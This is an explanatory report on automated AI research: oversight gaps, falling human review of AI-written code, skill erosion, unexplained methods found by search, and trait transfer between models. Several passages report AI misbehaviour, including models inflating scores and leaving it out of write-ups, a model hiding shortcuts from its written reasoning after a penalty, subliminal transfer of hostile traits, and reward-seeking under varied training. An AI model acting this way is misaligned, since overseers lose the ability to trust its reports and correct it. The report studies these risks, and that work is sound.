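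Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expected the extreme change to come without the four-year doubling beforehand. He accepted that weaker systems would come first but thought such predictions often come true in ways their supporters did not picture. For instance, a weaker system might exist only briefly or have little effect outside the company that built it. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

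A sudden jump is more likely in an area where few people have been working hard, because the first serious attempt can go far beyond the previous record. If many people have already been trying, they have probably found the easy gains, and a large jump is unlikely. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about 1 mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building. Thousands of people now work on making AI models more capable in general, which makes steady progress in general capability more likely. Many specific abilities, including dangerous ones, have received much less attention.

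*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 historical trends for sudden jumps, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the past. Because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, this figure is closer to an upper limit than to an average.

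The study covered two AI trends, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress at once. The trends were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the deep-learning boom. For image recognition, only two years of earlier data were available for comparison.

These results are good evidence against expecting a century of progress overnight, but not much evidence about smaller jumps. The study counted only jumps of at least ten years of progress, so it would have excluded Mythos Preview's five-month lead and even a single model that brought three years of progress. The rate of jumps also depends on whether it is measured per year or per data point. Large, clear jumps occurred about once in every thousand years of a trend's history, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. AI developers produce new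 data points far more often than shipbuilders did, so the rate per data point suggests much higher odds of a jump in the next few years than the rate per year does.

### Why apparent jumps matter to overseers

Company safety teams and government agencies have to act on what changed since their last check. Suppose the 50-step task is a cyberattack, and a safety team tests a model that gets each step right 95% of the time. The model fails in 92% of attempts, so the team may decide that light safeguards are enough. If the next model reaches 99%, it will succeed in more than half of its attempts, with the same safeguards in place. Measuring reliability at each step would have given the team some warning, but the second model would be just as dangerous.

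When a company delays releasing a model, its staff can watch a capability develop over months, but outside defenders have to deal with it all at once. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to fixing them. The people who had to write the fixes faced the same backlog whether the model was a sudden jump or part of a faster but steady climb.

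An agency that examines models only at release will also miss the period of internal use, when a company may already be relying on the new model to write code and run experiments for the next one.

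## Do the people responsible still understand what is being built?

While a company uses a new model internally, its own staff are almost the only people who could notice what has changed. How well they understand the work depends partly on how much of it they read. Some changes stay mysterious however carefully people study them. A separate, more ordinary problem is that nobody may take the time to study a change that an expert could understand in an hour. There is fairly good evidence that people read open-source AI code less closely than they did two years ago, but most of the evidence about the leading companies is testimony.

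### Eight times the code, the same number of hours

Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they used to. If they spend the same amount of time reading code as before, they spend about an eighth as long on each line.

Engineers who no longer write code may spend more time reading it. Suppose an engineer used to spend four hours a day writing 100 lines and one hour reviewing 100 lines of a colleague's. Each line got 144 seconds of attention from its author and 36 from its reviewer, or 180 in total. If agents now write 800 lines a day for that engineer, who spends all five hours reading them, each line gets 22.5 seconds, an eighth of the earlier total. Reading time per line falls only from 36 seconds to 22.5, but the author's 144 seconds are gone, along with the understanding that came from writing the line.

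Code is only part of what agents produce. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much text people would have to supervise if a company ran 10,000 automated researchers at once. An agent on current hardware can produce about 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents can produce 10 million a second, or roughly a trillion a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week reads 600,000 words. A thousand such readers would read 600 million words a week, or about 100 million a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as that, so a 500-word summary would have to cover about five million words.

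The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the number of agents grows with it, the ratio rises about 100-fold in four years, reaching a million to one.

Lermen's agents are hypothetical, and most of their tokens would be reasoning and failed attempts. People may not need to read all of these, just as they don't read a human researcher's every thought. But even if only one token in a thousand needed reading, a thousand people reading full time would read only a tenth of the tokens that needed it.

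Perhaps they don't need to read even that much, because most code has little to do with safety. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The Anthropic engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The error count shows that the fixes worked, so reading each one closely would probably have added little.

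It is hard to know which code is harmless. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives a fictional example of a program that runs many training experiments and passes the best model on to other teams. The team running it believes that the program ignores experiments that stopped early, but it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. It could therefore select a model that never finished its tests. A rule for missing values looks like routine code, but here it affects which model other people use. The objection is a good reason to read selectively, provided that somebody knows the system well enough to choose what to read.

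### Review comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues also measured how people review public code, using data on 2,135 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history) from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They included all public repositories from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects from 45 broader organisations, such as Google and Microsoft.

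They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before the project merges them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. To treat the periods alike, they ignored anything more than eight weeks after a proposal.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
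| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows come from dividing their monthly totals. They show that most of the fall in comments per line comes from longer changes. Reviewers write about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but the changes are 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Reviewers seem to give each change about the same amount of attention, whatever its length.

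The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. If reading time stayed constant, attention per line would fall to 35% of its old level. The drop in comments per line was close to this. They fell to 46% of their old level where the researchers detected no AI and 36% where they did.

The accounts that submit the most changes get the least review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet" accounts, which each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. Their share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. Other people reviewed about half of the fleet accounts' changes in early 2024 and 19.8% in June 2026. But much of that fall comes from projects that entered the data later. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 43.6% of fleet changes in June. The researchers picked these accounts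 by volume alone, without checking whether AI wrote the code, so an account that automatically updates version numbers could qualify.

Review comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer might have less to say because the code is cleaner, because an automated reviewer has already caught the small mistakes, or because asking an AI assistant is easier than asking the author. The line counts also include generated files that nobody was meant to read. Bodkin and colleagues treat a falling comment rate as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has declined.

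The data are even weaker evidence about closed companies. The researchers found traces of AI in only 17% of changes by the second quarter of 2026, while Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. The 17% is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace and some contributors have reasons to hide their use of AI. A company's staff might understand their code better than open-source contributors do, because the company can require them to review it and can record everything their agents do. But they might understand it less, because they have so much more AI-written code to read.

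Bodkin and colleagues found no frontier company that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand their agents' work. Anthropic publishes ratings on Epoch AI's automation scale, but these don't measure understanding. In August 2026, it reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%.

### Testimony from OpenAI and Anthropic

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), Daniel Selsam, who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years, writes that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. He adds, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the pseudonym roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another has produced.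 Roon said that people were still reading the code about one generation of models earlier.

An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". On days when everything works, the employee feels that automation does the job better than they ever will. If that experience is common, people could lose their understanding of the work and not notice until something fails.

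In July 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, put the company on step 3 of a scale of AI adoption and said it was "pushing toward 4". At step 3, people intervene only in exceptional cases. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

These four people's accounts can't show how common their experience is. Anthropic chose which employees' remarks to publish, and Selsam was arguing that future models could destroy humanity. But all four can reliably describe their own habits. Selsam also writes that designing experiments, interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to scale up still hold research back. People may therefore understand where a project is going while knowing little about its code.

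It may not matter much if the people responsible have stopped reading raw code. Programmers rarely read the chip instructions that a compiler produces from their source code, and software has stayed manageable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar comparison with higher-level programming languages, which let people build more complicated programs than they could in low-level code and still get roughly the behaviour they want.

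But a compiler translates source code that already states exactly what the program must do, and a person can read that code. An agent given a request in English has to make the many decisions the request leaves open. Chan and colleagues also note that compiler bugs are rare, though they can cause subtle problems. Agents make mistakes far more often and don't always report them. In Epoch AI's test, for example, two models inflated their scores by repeating experiments and barely mentioned it or left it out. The comparison with compilers works where people can write an exact specification and check that the code meets it, but much of AI research starts from a sentence or two, so the objection fails there for now.

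A better objection is that no one has ever understood the whole of a large system. Hundreds of people build a frontier model, and each knows only a part. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and the audits they propose wouldn't require anyone to understand the whole. Each important aspect of a piece of work would need at least one responsible person who can explain it. The audits would also exempt the inner workings of neural networks, which nobody in the industry understands well.

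Each part of a system should have at least one person who understands it. In an ordinary team, an engineer who meets unfamiliar code can usually ask the colleague who wrote it. If an agent wrote the code and nobody read it, no colleague can explain it, so the engineer has to ask an agent instead. That may work well, but the engineer must then trust the explanation or read the code to check it.

### How people lose the skill to supervise

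Time to read is little help to people who can't judge what they are reading. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation tends to erode this ability. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator who takes over from an automated machine needs skills that fade without use. People recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have lost the skill to control it. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual.

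Watching is no easier, since even highly motivated people can't pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" on a long series of sound code changes could easily become just as automatic. Lermen expects people to check automated research less once the first few results have turned out to be right.

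Supervising a machine is hardest when a company installs it because it makes better decisions than people do. The operator then has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Today's coding agents have not reached that point in most research, since experts can still find their mistakes when they look. But the argument applies more strongly as the agents improve.

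These effects can take years to appear. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would not have. AI companies are in a similar position, because their senior researchers learned to program before agents existed. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. The review relied on published cases, so it couldn't establish how widespread the ironies were.

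Researchers have more time to react than plant operators, who may have only seconds or minutes. A company can usually stop a training run and spend a day reading the code. This is expensive, but it gives people time to rebuild their understanding of what the system was doing. It doesn't give them skills they have lost or never acquired.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire such skills when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

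The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. Anthropic's chart shows averages of about 50% with AI and 65% without. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about 77% of the people without it. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

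The widest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This matters for supervision because finding faults is a large part of a supervisor's job.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four participants who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the differences may partly reflect who was keener to learn.

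An earlier pilot with 20 people found a larger effect on the quiz (d = 1.7), although its AI group did finish sooner. In other pilots, some of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, 35% in the first and about a quarter after stricter warnings.

The main experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it doesn't show what happens over years. It also studied people learning something new, while Bainbridge's argument is largely about experts forgetting what they know. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would harm learning more than the chat assistant in their experiment did, because people can delegate to an agent without thinking about what to ask.

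Other research suggests that AI's effect on skill depends on whether it replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their online practice with their entry to contests that ban AI. The patterns are consistent with people still qualifying when they use AI alongside practice, but not when they use it instead. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers and found that 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them, and that some had learned new skills with AI's help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can easily see how much their staff produce, but they rarely measure what those staff could do without AI.

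### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The gap accounts for changes in need, since a company needs less oversight if its agents make fewer mistakes and more if they work faster. The paper also distinguishes the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. A company can have plenty of capacity and not use it, for instance because checking costs money or delays a release.

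| | How automation can narrow the gap | How it can widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight that the company can provide or does provide | Researchers have more time to check; agents leave detailed records; AI tools check work cheaply and continuously | Results become harder to follow; fewer people work on research; those who remain lose detailed knowledge or are in a hurry |
| Oversight that the research needs | Agents make fewer mistakes than people | Agents make more mistakes, produce more work, or bring larger capability gains, which raise the stakes of each decision |

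The increase in the volume of code is the best documented of these effects. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026. But if there is eight times as much code, with as many faults per line as before, there are eight times as many faults. An automated reviewer that caught a third of them would still leave more than five times the original number. To keep the total from rising, agents would have to make only an eighth as many faults per line as people did.

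Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often over time, even on the most open-ended tasks. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people have stopped looking for them. Bodkin and colleagues also note that a person may intervene because they understand the code or only because the output looks wrong.

The detailed records help only if someone reads them, and Lermen's estimate suggests AI systems would have to do most of the reading. Researchers could spend the time that automation saves on oversight, but Chan and colleagues point out that they may instead spend it on making models more capable, which would increase the need for oversight.

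## Can a change improve a model when nobody knows why it works?

People could not explain every change even if they had more time to read the code. Researchers have often adopted methods that measurably improve models without knowing why they work, and automated search easily produces such methods because it selects changes by their scores. So far this has mostly been harmless, and explanations have usually followed months or years later. But a change can affect behaviour that nobody was measuring, and a model can pass traits to another model through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

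### Search without reasons

A researcher who tests a change usually has some reason to expect it to help. If the change works, the result is also evidence that the reason was right. In a random search, the computer alters a line of code without any such reason, trains a model and keeps the change if the score rises. The log can contain every edit and score but no explanation of why any edit worked.

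Language models give reasons for the changes they propose, but a loop like AlphaEvolve's scores only the code, so a good change is as likely to be kept with a wrong explanation as with a correct one. AI systems may also become good at picking ideas without anyone knowing how they do it. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

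In the same way, when an edit raises the score, the search keeps the edit's side effects, unless they lower the score.

### The Lion optimiser

The optimiser Lion is a well-documented case because researchers published the search, the strange program it found and, later, a theory of why that program works. An optimiser adjusts a model's parameters during training. It uses a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change to that parameter would affect the loss. The usual optimiser, AdamW, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate the parameter's next update.

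*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a search at Google for a better optimiser, with each candidate written as a short program. The search began with 1,000 programs based on AdamW. In each cycle, the computer picked two programs at random, copied the better one and made a random change to the copy, such as adding, deleting or altering a line. New lines could use any of 45 mathematical functions. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. The researchers also tried more than two million random programs, and the best was much worse than AdamW.

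To save computing power, each program trained only a small model, which took less than 20 minutes on one chip. The real training runs could be more than 10,000 times as large, and many programs that did well on the small tasks did badly on larger ones. In half of 50 searches, this problem appeared early, while scores on the small tasks were still rising. So the researchers tested the most promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times as large. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

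By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output. A computer removed such lines from the winning program, but the remaining code still contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, which have no obvious place in an optimiser. The researchers simplified the program in four steps.

1. They deleted the hyperbolic cosine, because the program overwrote its result before using it.
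2. They deleted the arcsine and a line that capped large gradients, because models trained just as well without them.
3. Three lines squared a number m, took the square root and divided m by the result. Since m/√(m²) is always +1 or −1 (unless m is zero), they replaced all three with the sign of m.
4. Two lines mixed the gradient into a running average, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1. Together they do the same as one line with a constant of 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99.

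The result is Lion:

direction = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

"Momentum" is the running average of past gradients. Lion also uses weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Apart from that pull, all parameters move by the same amount, differing only in direction. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average instead of two.

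On one large image dataset, Lion reached the same accuracy as AdamW with as little as a fifth of the pretraining compute. It made no difference to the language-modelling loss on a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens. Google used it in production to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

A person could now read the whole algorithm in a minute and still not know why it worked. The researchers' intuition was that taking the sign adds noise, which helps a model cope with new examples. They had some evidence for this. An image model trained with Lion made more errors on its training data than one trained with AdamW but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images.

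A theory came in October 2023, eight months after Lion. Chen, Liu and colleagues, in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, a different group at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that an algorithm from a random search comes with no guarantee that it will work in general. They proved that Lion minimises the loss while keeping every parameter below a fixed size. That limit is 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The reason is visible in a single step, which changes a parameter x by

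ε × (±1 − λx)

where ε is the step size. If λ is 10 and x is 0.2, then λx is 2, and x changes by either −ε or −3ε. The parameter shrinks whatever the gradient is, and keeps shrinking until it reaches the limit of 0.1. When the group trained an image network with λ = 10, all its parameters were within the limit after about 200 steps.

Users can apply the theory to choose how strong the weight decay should be. If the limit is loose enough to include the best solution, weight decay only speeds up training, but a tighter limit raises the final loss. The theory also showed that every earlier run using Lion with weight decay had pushed its parameters towards this limit, whether or not the people running it knew. This side effect seems harmless, but benchmark scores would not have revealed it. The theory doesn't explain why Lion trained better image models than AdamW.

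Later searches have produced similar puzzles. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes an evolved optimiser that also takes signs but switches off bias correction, a standard part of Adam that adjusts for its running averages starting at zero. The paper makes two reasonable guesses about why the design works, both after the result was known. Bias correction may have been unnecessary because the optimiser also begins training with small steps, and the optimiser's unusually short memory for past gradients may suit the 500-step runs used in the search. It recommends testing the short memory on longer runs.

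### A learning rule that is itself a neural network

The Lion team could simplify what it found because the search produced a short program. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a method for discovering how a reinforcement-learning agent should learn, but this method doesn't produce a short program that could be simplified in the same way.

People normally write an agent's learning rule as equations. Under such a rule, the agent might predict how much reward each action will bring, compare the prediction with what happened and adjust its network accordingly. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces those equations. It receives the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces the targets the agent learns to match. The agent also makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance.

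The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first its advice is useless. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own environment. The system measures how well they do, calculates how to change the meta-network to improve their results, and repeats. One version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, came from a larger set that also included harder environments. The resulting rules matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several benchmarks, including games not used to discover them.

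Oh and colleagues could explain how they produced the rule and part of what it had learned. They found that the extra predictions contained information about the near future, such as whether a large reward was coming and how undecided the agent would soon be about its actions. But this is a much more limited understanding than they would have from an equation that another researcher could simplify or prove something about. An earlier method, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), had already found its own alternative to the usual predictions of reward.

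Oh and colleagues also made the whole discovery process exactly repeatable and released the code and the parameters of Disco103. Anyone can therefore reproduce or use the rule, but reading its parameters will not show how it works.

Without an explanation, it is hard to predict where such a rule will fail, so researchers have to test it in each new setting. In November 2026, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* compared Disco103 with a human-designed method, and with a version of that method that uses a learned optimiser, on tasks where agents have to cooperate. Unlike in single-agent learning, each agent's learning changes the situation its partner faces. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) replaced the human-designed training games with sixteen randomly generated environments, and could not tell whether longer training would produce a competitive rule.

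These are small academic projects. Companies rarely publish the methods their AI systems find. OpenAI, for example, has disclosed too little about how GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna for outsiders to know how well anyone understood the method.

### Human researchers do this too

People were adopting methods they could not explain long before AI systems could find such methods for them. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested several new designs for one of the Transformer's two main kinds of layer. The new layers process the input in two parallel ways and multiply the results, so that one can scale the other up or down. Shazeer made the layers a third narrower to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same.

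Replacing the standard layer with a design called SwiGLU lowered the loss in a short training run from 1.997 to 1.944. Repeated runs of the same design differed by about 0.01 or less, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Shazeer wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence" and gave no explanation for why the design worked.

SwiGLU layers became a standard part of open-weight language models anyway. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offered a partial explanation. A network learns some patterns in its data much faster than others, and the condition number measures this unevenness. In the worst case, the number of training steps grows in proportion to it. For a simple two-layer network with n training examples and d numbers describing each one, Lyu and colleagues show that these layers reduce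 the condition number from roughly n/d to n/d². Their experiments suggest that the layers mainly speed up training and do little to help a model generalise to new examples. The proof assumes random inputs and very wide networks, so it can't fully explain what happens in a large Transformer.

Batch normalisation, by contrast, came with an explanation that was probably wrong. The method rescales the inputs to each layer during training. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, argued that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", the tendency of each layer's inputs to change as the earlier layers learn. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) called this the most widespread explanation.

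Three years after people began using batch normalisation, *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) tested this explanation by deliberately adding the shift back. The altered networks had much more shift than networks without batch normalisation, yet they still trained better. The study proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, which makes it easier to reduce.

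Muon, the optimizer that set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, also worked before anyone had a good theory of it. Chen, Li and Liu later used the theory developed for Lion to explain part of Muon's behaviour in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*. An unexplained discovery can therefore lead to a better understanding of other methods, including ones that people invented.

This history is a good reason not to reject a change just because nobody can explain it. A company that had waited for a theory of why SwiGLU works would have spent six years training worse models. Testing can also be enough when a change affects only something easy to measure, such as the time a program takes to run.

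### What automation adds

Automation could produce unexplained changes much faster than people can explain them. If a company adopts one such change a year and each takes three years to explain, it will have about three unexplained changes in use at once. If automated research produces one a week, the company will have about 156. Explanations can take less than three years, as Lion's theory did at eight months, and AI systems may also speed them up. But at one change a week, each explanation would have to take only three weeks to keep the number at three. A company also has less reason to pay for an explanation than for the next improvement.

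The changes can also affect one another. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and thirty form 435. Thirty changes that can each be on or off allow about a billion combinations, too many for researchers to test. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* could detect that improvements overlapped because the overlap affected the quantity it measured. But an interaction that made a model more willing to deceive its users would not appear in the loss.

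A change made by AI may also have no human author who can answer questions about it. Shazeer could not explain why the gated layers worked, but he could tell colleagues why he had tried them and which versions had failed. The search that found Lion could not provide such information. A language-model agent can answer questions about its work, often with a more complete record than a person would keep, but its answers may be wrong or incomplete, as the models' write-ups were in Epoch AI's test. Chan and colleagues add that automated research might produce results based on unfamiliar mathematics, which people could find hard to follow even with a full explanation, though they don't report a case of this.

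### What can pass from one model to the next

AI companies often train models on text written by other models. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that such text can pass on a trait of the model that wrote it, even when the text has no visible connection to that trait.

Researchers told a "teacher" model, based on GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved owls had no such effect.

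The method also worked with a harmful trait. The researchers used a model that had become hostile to people after training on insecure code to generate numbers, then filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models. AI classifiers could not reliably detect the traits in the data.

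The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When the researchers used a teacher and a student from different model families, the trait generally did not pass. Their mathematical explanation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model plus a small change Δ to its parameters. For a small Δ, its outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student also starts from the base model, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. How far that step moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change depends on

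Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can never be negative. The student moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the data are about. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so this guarantee disappears.

Later work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of it to a few tokens where teachers with different traits would have produced different output. Leaving those tokens out of the training mostly prevented the transfer, as did small changes such as rewording the prompts. A company that rewrites or mixes its training data may therefore prevent the transfer without trying to.

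Training can also change how openly a model describes what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives Google's account of a mistake in one training run. A penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

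Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google found the cause, and cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. If nobody had looked for unmentioned shortcuts, the company might have kept the change because it seemed to help. It could also have used the model's reasoning to train a successor, which might have learned to leave out the same things.

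Some traits may spread because training rewards them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for this. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that.

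Two simpler models help explain why. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, where a model's initial habits strongly influence what it learns, because the more often it already uses a strategy, the more chances it has to earn rewards with it. *Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning to reward-seeking and finds that even a very rare tendency can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

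Suppose a model tries reward-seeking in 0.1% of its attempts in every environment. In one environment, it also uses a trick in 1% of its attempts, and that trick works nowhere else. If the model trains only in that environment, it practises the trick ten times as often as reward-seeking, so the trick will probably become its main strategy. If the same amount of training is split evenly among 100 environments, each with its own trick, the model practises any one trick in only 0.01% of its attempts, a tenth as often as reward-seeking.

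AI tools make varied training easier because they can generate thousands of environments. If the prediction is right, automated research could encourage reward-seeking without anyone intending it. But honestly trying to do the task also works in many environments, provided that the graders reward it, so the prediction is most worrying where graders make mistakes that a model can exploit. These mathematical models don't show how common reward-seeking is in any company's systems.

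### Whether small flaws build up

Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control of the models. It also considers that models might instead be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions people have missed. Anthropic says one of the things it is least certain about is how alignment would turn out under full recursive self-improvement.

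If a flaw appears in a share p of a model's tasks and each generation multiplies that share by k, the share after n generations is p × kⁿ, as long as it remains small. A flaw that starts in 0.1% of tasks reaches about 6% after ten generations if k is 1.5, but falls to about 0.003% if k is 0.7. Nobody has published a measurement of k over several generations of frontier models, and it probably differs from one flaw to another.

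The value of k depends partly on how much of a flaw reaches the successor. Subliminal learning can pass on a flaw when a company uses one version of a model to make training data for another version of the same base model. It probably passes on much less, or nothing, when the company pretrains a new base model from scratch. Flaws can still be passed on in more ordinary ways. An AI system that writes graders could make the same mistake in all of them, such as rewarding confident answers even when they are wrong. Its successor would then learn to sound confident, whichever base model it started from.

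Training can then strengthen what the successor inherits, as van der Weij and colleagues predict for reward-seeking, while testing and correction can weaken it. Companies look for bad behaviour in every new model and train against what they find, which should keep k below 1 for flaws that are easy to see. They can't do this for flaws their tests miss, and Google's mistake shows that a penalty can make a flaw harder to see without removing it. The flaws most likely to grow are therefore those that are rare, hard to detect and useful for scoring well. The experiments on subliminal learning show that one model can pass traits to another, but nobody has yet shown a flaw growing over a series of frontier models that each built the next.

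## How well can such jumps be forecast?

Even the people who build a model often can't explain why it is better than the last one, so forecasters mostly extend past trends. This works while the pace is steady, but in 2026 the pace changed and many forecasts were too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and that METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. METR then estimated a speed-up of about 2x at Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x, so the top of Greenblatt's range could still prove right, but the central estimates are far apart.

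### Errors in both directions

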